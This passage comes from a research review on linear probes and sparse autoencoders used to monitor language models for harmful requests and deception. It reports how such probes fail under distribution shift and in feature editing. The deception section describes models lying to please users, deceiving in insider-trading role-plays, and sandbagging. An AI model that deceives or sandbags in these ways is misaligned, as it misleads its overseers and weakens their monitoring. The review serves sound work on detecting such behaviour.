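
A shortage of training data could produce the same pattern even if overlap did no harm. In toy models, features that rarely occur together tend to overlap. A language model trained on few examples that combine two concepts might therefore represent them with overlapping directions and, separately, have learned little about combining them.

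Lu and colleagues could check this only in SCAN, where they knew all of the training data. In 11 of 13 settings, their score predicted errors better than how often the concepts occurred, either individually or together. Commands made of common concepts were slightly more likely to fail, the opposite of what a simple shortage of examples would produce.

They also trained models on identical data with different random seeds. For each of 75 models, they compared how well its own interference ranking and those of the other 74 predicted its errors. On average, about 33 of the other rankings did better than the model's own, compared with 37 expected by chance. In this test, a model's geometry therefore contained only a little information about its own particular weaknesses. Most of the score's predictive power may come from the task and training data that all the models shared.

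Haputhanthri and colleagues instead trained vision-language models to write down coordinates one object at a time, and the binding errors disappeared in their tests. This fits the idea that objects interfere when a model processes them together, but it does not isolate the effect of the angle.

If overlap causes the errors, developers could try to separate the directions. But if a shortage of examples causes both the overlap and the errors, separating the directions would do little, and the model would need more training on the combination.

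An experiment with SCAN could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would train models on identical data but add a term to the training loss that pushes two concepts apart in some models and together in others. If overlap causes failure, the models with more overlap should make more errors on commands that combine the two concepts, but not on commands that use only one. The researchers would then add examples of the combination while keeping the angle between the two concepts fixed. If those examples removed the errors, the angle alone would not be enough to cause them.

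Rotating a concept's direction in a trained model would be a weaker test, because the later layers have learned to use the original direction. The model could make errors after the rotation just because those layers no longer detect the concept. To rule this out, the researchers would have to rotate the later layers' readouts to match and check that the model still handled each concept correctly on its own.

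## Detecting and changing concepts in deployed language models

A developer who wants to catch harmful requests can monitor a language model's activations as well as its answers. The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear readout trained on activations from labelled harmful and harmless requests. Running a probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. But users will phrase requests in ways the training examples didn't cover, so the probe has to generalize beyond them.

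Training a probe on blunt questions and testing it on role-plays is the same test as cross-condition generalization in the monkey recordings. The main difference is that the monkey experiments combined context, value and action in every possible way, so none of the three could be predicted from another, whereas harmful and harmless requests in probe datasets differ in many ways besides harm. A probe can learn any of those differences instead of harm.

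Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold above which a probe labels an example harmful, so a probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify many examples if that threshold is poorly chosen.

### Probes for harmful requests

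Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models. The probes were over 98 percent accurate on new examples from their training datasets, but much less accurate on other datasets. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
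| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The Gemma probe flagged about 10 percent of the harmless Dolly requests but none of the harmful HarmBench ones, so no threshold could have separated the two groups cleanly.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests while keeping their form. For example, they changed "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on AdvBench classified 79 percent of these harmless versions as harmful. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions, the probe classified 96 percent correctly. It had relied heavily on how harmful requests are usually worded.

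Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a smaller drop with more varied training data. Fomin combined 18 datasets, trained probes on all but one and tested them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in an ordinary test to 0.912 on left-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Many of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless requests, so a probe could classify a request correctly by identifying its dataset. This shortcut probably doesn't fully explain the drop, which also appeared in datasets that contained both kinds of request.

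Probes can do much better than this. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B that reached an AUROC of 0.999 on new datasets and prompt styles. Their training data included disguised harmful requests and harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as counting the words in a passage, so the probe could not rely on alarming vocabulary alone. They also removed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless sets. In an early version, only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have used question marks to identify harmless prompts.

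The two results are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, but the training data probably explain much of the difference. When a probe is trained on more combinations of wording and intent, fewer misleading directions fit its training data. Similarly, a readout trained on three corners of a cube's face generalizes more reliably than one trained on a single corner.

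### Probes for lies and deception

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one type transferred well to the others. They did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt asked it to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on this last setting scored only about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which suggests it had learned something close to the opposite direction.

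A single probe trained on all the settings did about as well as the best separate probes. The model therefore had a direction that worked across these settings, but probes trained on only one setting did not find it.

Ying and colleagues could account for the pattern of transfer almost perfectly by comparing probe directions. Let w_A be the direction of a probe trained in setting A, w_B the direction of one trained in the test setting, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations in the test setting. Their similarity measure is

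w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

It explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine, which weights all directions equally, even those along which the activations barely vary.

This has limited value as a forecast because the expression is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe is nearly perfect there, so any probe that agrees with it must also do well. Calculating this similarity also requires labelled examples from the new setting, and a developer who has those could simply train on them. Before release, the developer can instead check whether the directions are parallel across several *familiar* settings, though this gives a less certain answer.

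Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also found that the information was present but the probe had learned the wrong direction. They trained a probe on lies that Llama-3.1-8B told in role-plays. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests, and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Probes trained on the test settings reached 0.87 to 0.95, even when limited to the top 100 principal components of the role-play data.

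Yoo and Skapars then restricted the role-play probe to a few of those components. The table shows its AUROC in the two harder settings.

| Components available to the role-play probe | Insider trading (harder test) | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| About 15, chosen using labelled test examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 19, chosen by a language model without test examples | 0.881 | 0.662 |

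For the last row, a language model described what each component seemed to represent and rated how well it would generalize. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports a similar benefit from restricting probes to a few directions that distinguish harmful from harmless personas. In both cases, the probe had fewer dimensions in which to learn accidental features of its training data.

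A single probe may still not be enough to detect every type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by 0.032 with a universal probe, but by 0.108 when they picked the best probe for each type of deception. They picked these probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that deception probes also raise false alarms, often responding to harmless sarcasm or recitation.

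### Asking the model to classify the input

A developer can also change the activations to make them easier to read. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. They tested this on three open models, leaving out one dataset at a time. The instruction raised the probes' average AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen, where it was already close to the maximum.

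In Gemma, the directions for different sources of malicious prompts were scattered, and the instruction brought them closer to a shared direction. AUROC on a source left out of training rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Similarly, the epilepsy patients' hippocampal neurons developed an abstract geometry after verbal instructions. But aligning the directions cannot fully explain the instruction's benefit, because Llama benefited most even though its directions already transferred well without the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.93.

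Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped almost as much, raising AUROC by 3.6 points in Llama and 2.7 in Gemma. Having to make any decision about the message seems to organize the activations. This helps detection, but better transfer therefore doesn't prove that the probe detects harmfulness itself. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that instructions to assess truth also improved some transfer from arithmetic to factual statements, but probes still failed on harder tasks.

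### Does unmixing the features help?

If probes fail because they pick up accidental features, separating the features first with a sparse autoencoder might help. A probe could then use only the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary related to harm. Smith and colleagues expected such probes to transfer better than dense probes, which use the raw activations.

They found the opposite. A probe that used a single dictionary feature could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but were clearly worse than the dense probe on the shifted data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

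Part of the reason is that the autoencoder discards information. Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on its reconstructions of the activations. These probes performed worse than probes trained on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar data and by 0.048 on shifted data, about 27 times as much. A developer who tested only on familiar data would hardly have noticed the loss.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on 113 classification tasks. For eight of them, they also changed the test inputs, for instance by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average than sparse-autoencoder probes. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant improved the sparse probes by 0.024 and 0.052 AUROC in two of the three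 tasks examined, so separating the features had not by itself kept the probes from using accidental ones. When Fomin left whole datasets out of training and tested on them, the sparse probes had an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.912 for dense ones.

The results are mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether probes could tell if a question was answerable, and found that transfer varied widely for both methods. In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that autoencoder features classified shifted images better than the original activations did, though this may be because the autoencoders had extra training on a related image collection. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that autoencoders are better suited to finding unknown concepts than to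 acting on known ones. For example, Smith and colleagues found the question-mark problem by inspecting autoencoder features, and removing it then helped the dense probe too.

### Probes on packed features

Newer work suggests that unmixing could help with new combinations of features if researchers knew the right feature directions. Suppose a layer stores three yes-or-no features in two dimensions, as unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, and at most two features are present at once. A developer trains a probe for feature 1 on every combination except features 1 and 3 together.

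The probe that separates the training examples by the widest margin is tilted 30 degrees from feature 1's direction towards feature 2's. On these examples, it gives 0.87 whenever feature 1 is present and 0 or less whenever it is absent, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.43. When features 1 and 3 occur together for the first time, the probe gives 0 and misses feature 1. A probe trained on the same combinations would have detected feature 1 if the three features had perpendicular directions.

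The packed layer still contains enough information to tell whether feature 1 is active. A readout along feature 1's own direction, with a threshold of 0.25, is correct for every combination. Sparse coding, which searches for the fewest features whose directions add up to the activation, is also correct for every combination.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse coding with linear probes on synthetic data with up to 10,000 features, leaving some combinations of features out of training. Sparse coding with the true feature directions was about 97 percent accurate on the new combinations, regardless of the number of features. When sparse coding had to learn the directions, it reached 92 percent with up to 500 features, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe. With more features, it was less accurate than the probe.

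Sparse autoencoders did no better than linear probes, mainly because many of the directions in their learned dictionaries were wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed this by combining an autoencoder's dictionary with a sparse-coding search, which did not meaningfully improve recovery.

Ignoring constant factors, recovering 100 active features out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with sparse coding, but about 20,000 with a linear map. A layer with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. But a safety probe has to find only one concept, and some errors are often tolerable, so its task is easier than recovering every feature.

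It is unclear how much this matters in real language models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8 percent for sparse coding, 95.6 percent for linear probes and 94.6 percent for autoencoders. These tests used familiar kinds of text, because no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts.

### Why editing one feature changes others

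A probe can succeed even if nothing downstream uses the concept, as can a decoder of brain activity. Shi and colleagues therefore place probe results near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features. Claims near the top require an edit and a measured change in behaviour.

Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers over wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one setting increased the correct answer's odds by about 5 percent on average, while the direction shared by all settings reduced them by about 7 percent. The shared direction was at a disadvantage because it also reflected lies told to please a user, which have little to do with factual recall. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best one for changing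 it.

Overlap creates a separate problem. In h = Wf, increasing feature j by δ adds δwⱼ to the activations, so a readout for feature k changes by δ⟨wₖ, wⱼ⟩. For directions of length 1, the sum of the squared changes in all the other readouts is

δ² Σₖ≠ⱼ ⟨wₖ, wⱼ⟩²

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) proved that, for a simplified model, a bound on the average output error after an edit grows with this sum. They then tried to reduce the overlap in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the squared inner products between its feature directions, placed it in the middle of the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems.

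To test the edits, they replaced the feature for one male first name with the feature for another in 30 word problems. With 12 names, this gave 3,960 cases. An ideal edit would change the name without changing the reasoning.

| Measurement | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New name appears in the answer | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| Original wording preserved, in order | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Difference in the features used (0 if identical) | 0.222 | 0.214 |

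Mathematical accuracy did not differ significantly. The name swap clearly improved, but the two direct measures of side effects barely changed, and with weaker penalties both were worse than with no penalty. The correct answers did not depend on the names, so keeping the arithmetic correct was a fairly easy test. A harder test would change a feature the calculation depends on and check that only the appropriate steps change.

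A drawback was that the autoencoder used only about two thirds as many features with the strongest penalty as without it. This could explain some of the improvement, since fewer active features leave fewer to disturb. The penalty could also remove rare features that mathematics problems never test, such as the one for a dangerous chemical. Miller and colleagues measured performance only on mathematics, so the effect on other tasks is unknown.

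Features cannot be completely isolated, because the dictionary had 65,536 directions in only 2,304 dimensions. Under a mathematical limit called the Welch bound, each feature's squared overlaps with the others must sum to at least 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27, on average. If that overlap were spread evenly, editing one feature would change every other readout by about 2 percent of the size of the edit. A threshold could filter out a change that small, but a later layer that adds up thousands of them might still be affected. Random directions come close to the same limit, so a penalty on overlap can mainly remove the extra overlap that training creates.

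### Fine-tuning and overlapping features

Fine-tuning could have similar side effects. If training on a narrow task pushes activations along one feature's direction, readouts for overlapping features should shift too, even if those features never appear in the training examples.

Ying and colleagues compared models before and after they were trained as chat assistants. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected lies told to please a user with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original versions of Llama 8B and 70B, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The probe directions for the two kinds of lie had also moved further apart. Developers should therefore retest probes after fine-tuning. But the comparison does not show that a change to one feature altered another through their overlap, since the assistant training may have affected both kinds of lie directly.

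Researchers could test whether changes to one feature spread to overlapping features by measuring the overlaps in a model, fine-tuning it on a narrow task and checking whether the features that overlap most with the trained one change most. They would have to compare features whose meanings are equally related to the task. Features with related meanings often overlap, so they could change together simply because the training examples involve both.

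### Failures the brain findings would have predicted

The recordings from monkeys suggested that a probe could work well in familiar settings and fail in a new one, as the context decoder did in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The work on abstract geometry also explains why training on several settings helps. The number of mixed neurons is a poor guide to transfer, so there was little reason to expect that unmixing features alone would improve transfer.

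The brain findings gave no reason to expect that sparse autoencoders would make transfer worse. That effect depends on the information the autoencoders discard and the directions they get wrong, and neither has a counterpart in the brain recordings.

They also give little indication of which accidental features a probe will learn. Experimenters try to balance their conditions so that such features cannot be used to predict the answer. Developers should likewise vary wording, format and topic independently of harm before they interpret a probe's direction.

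The prediction that edits will have side effects comes from the geometry of superposition, not from findings about mixed selectivity. Most of the brain studies only recorded activity, and the rest suppressed whole areas. To test the prediction in an animal, researchers would have to shift activity along one variable's direction and measure how much the animal's use of other variables changes.
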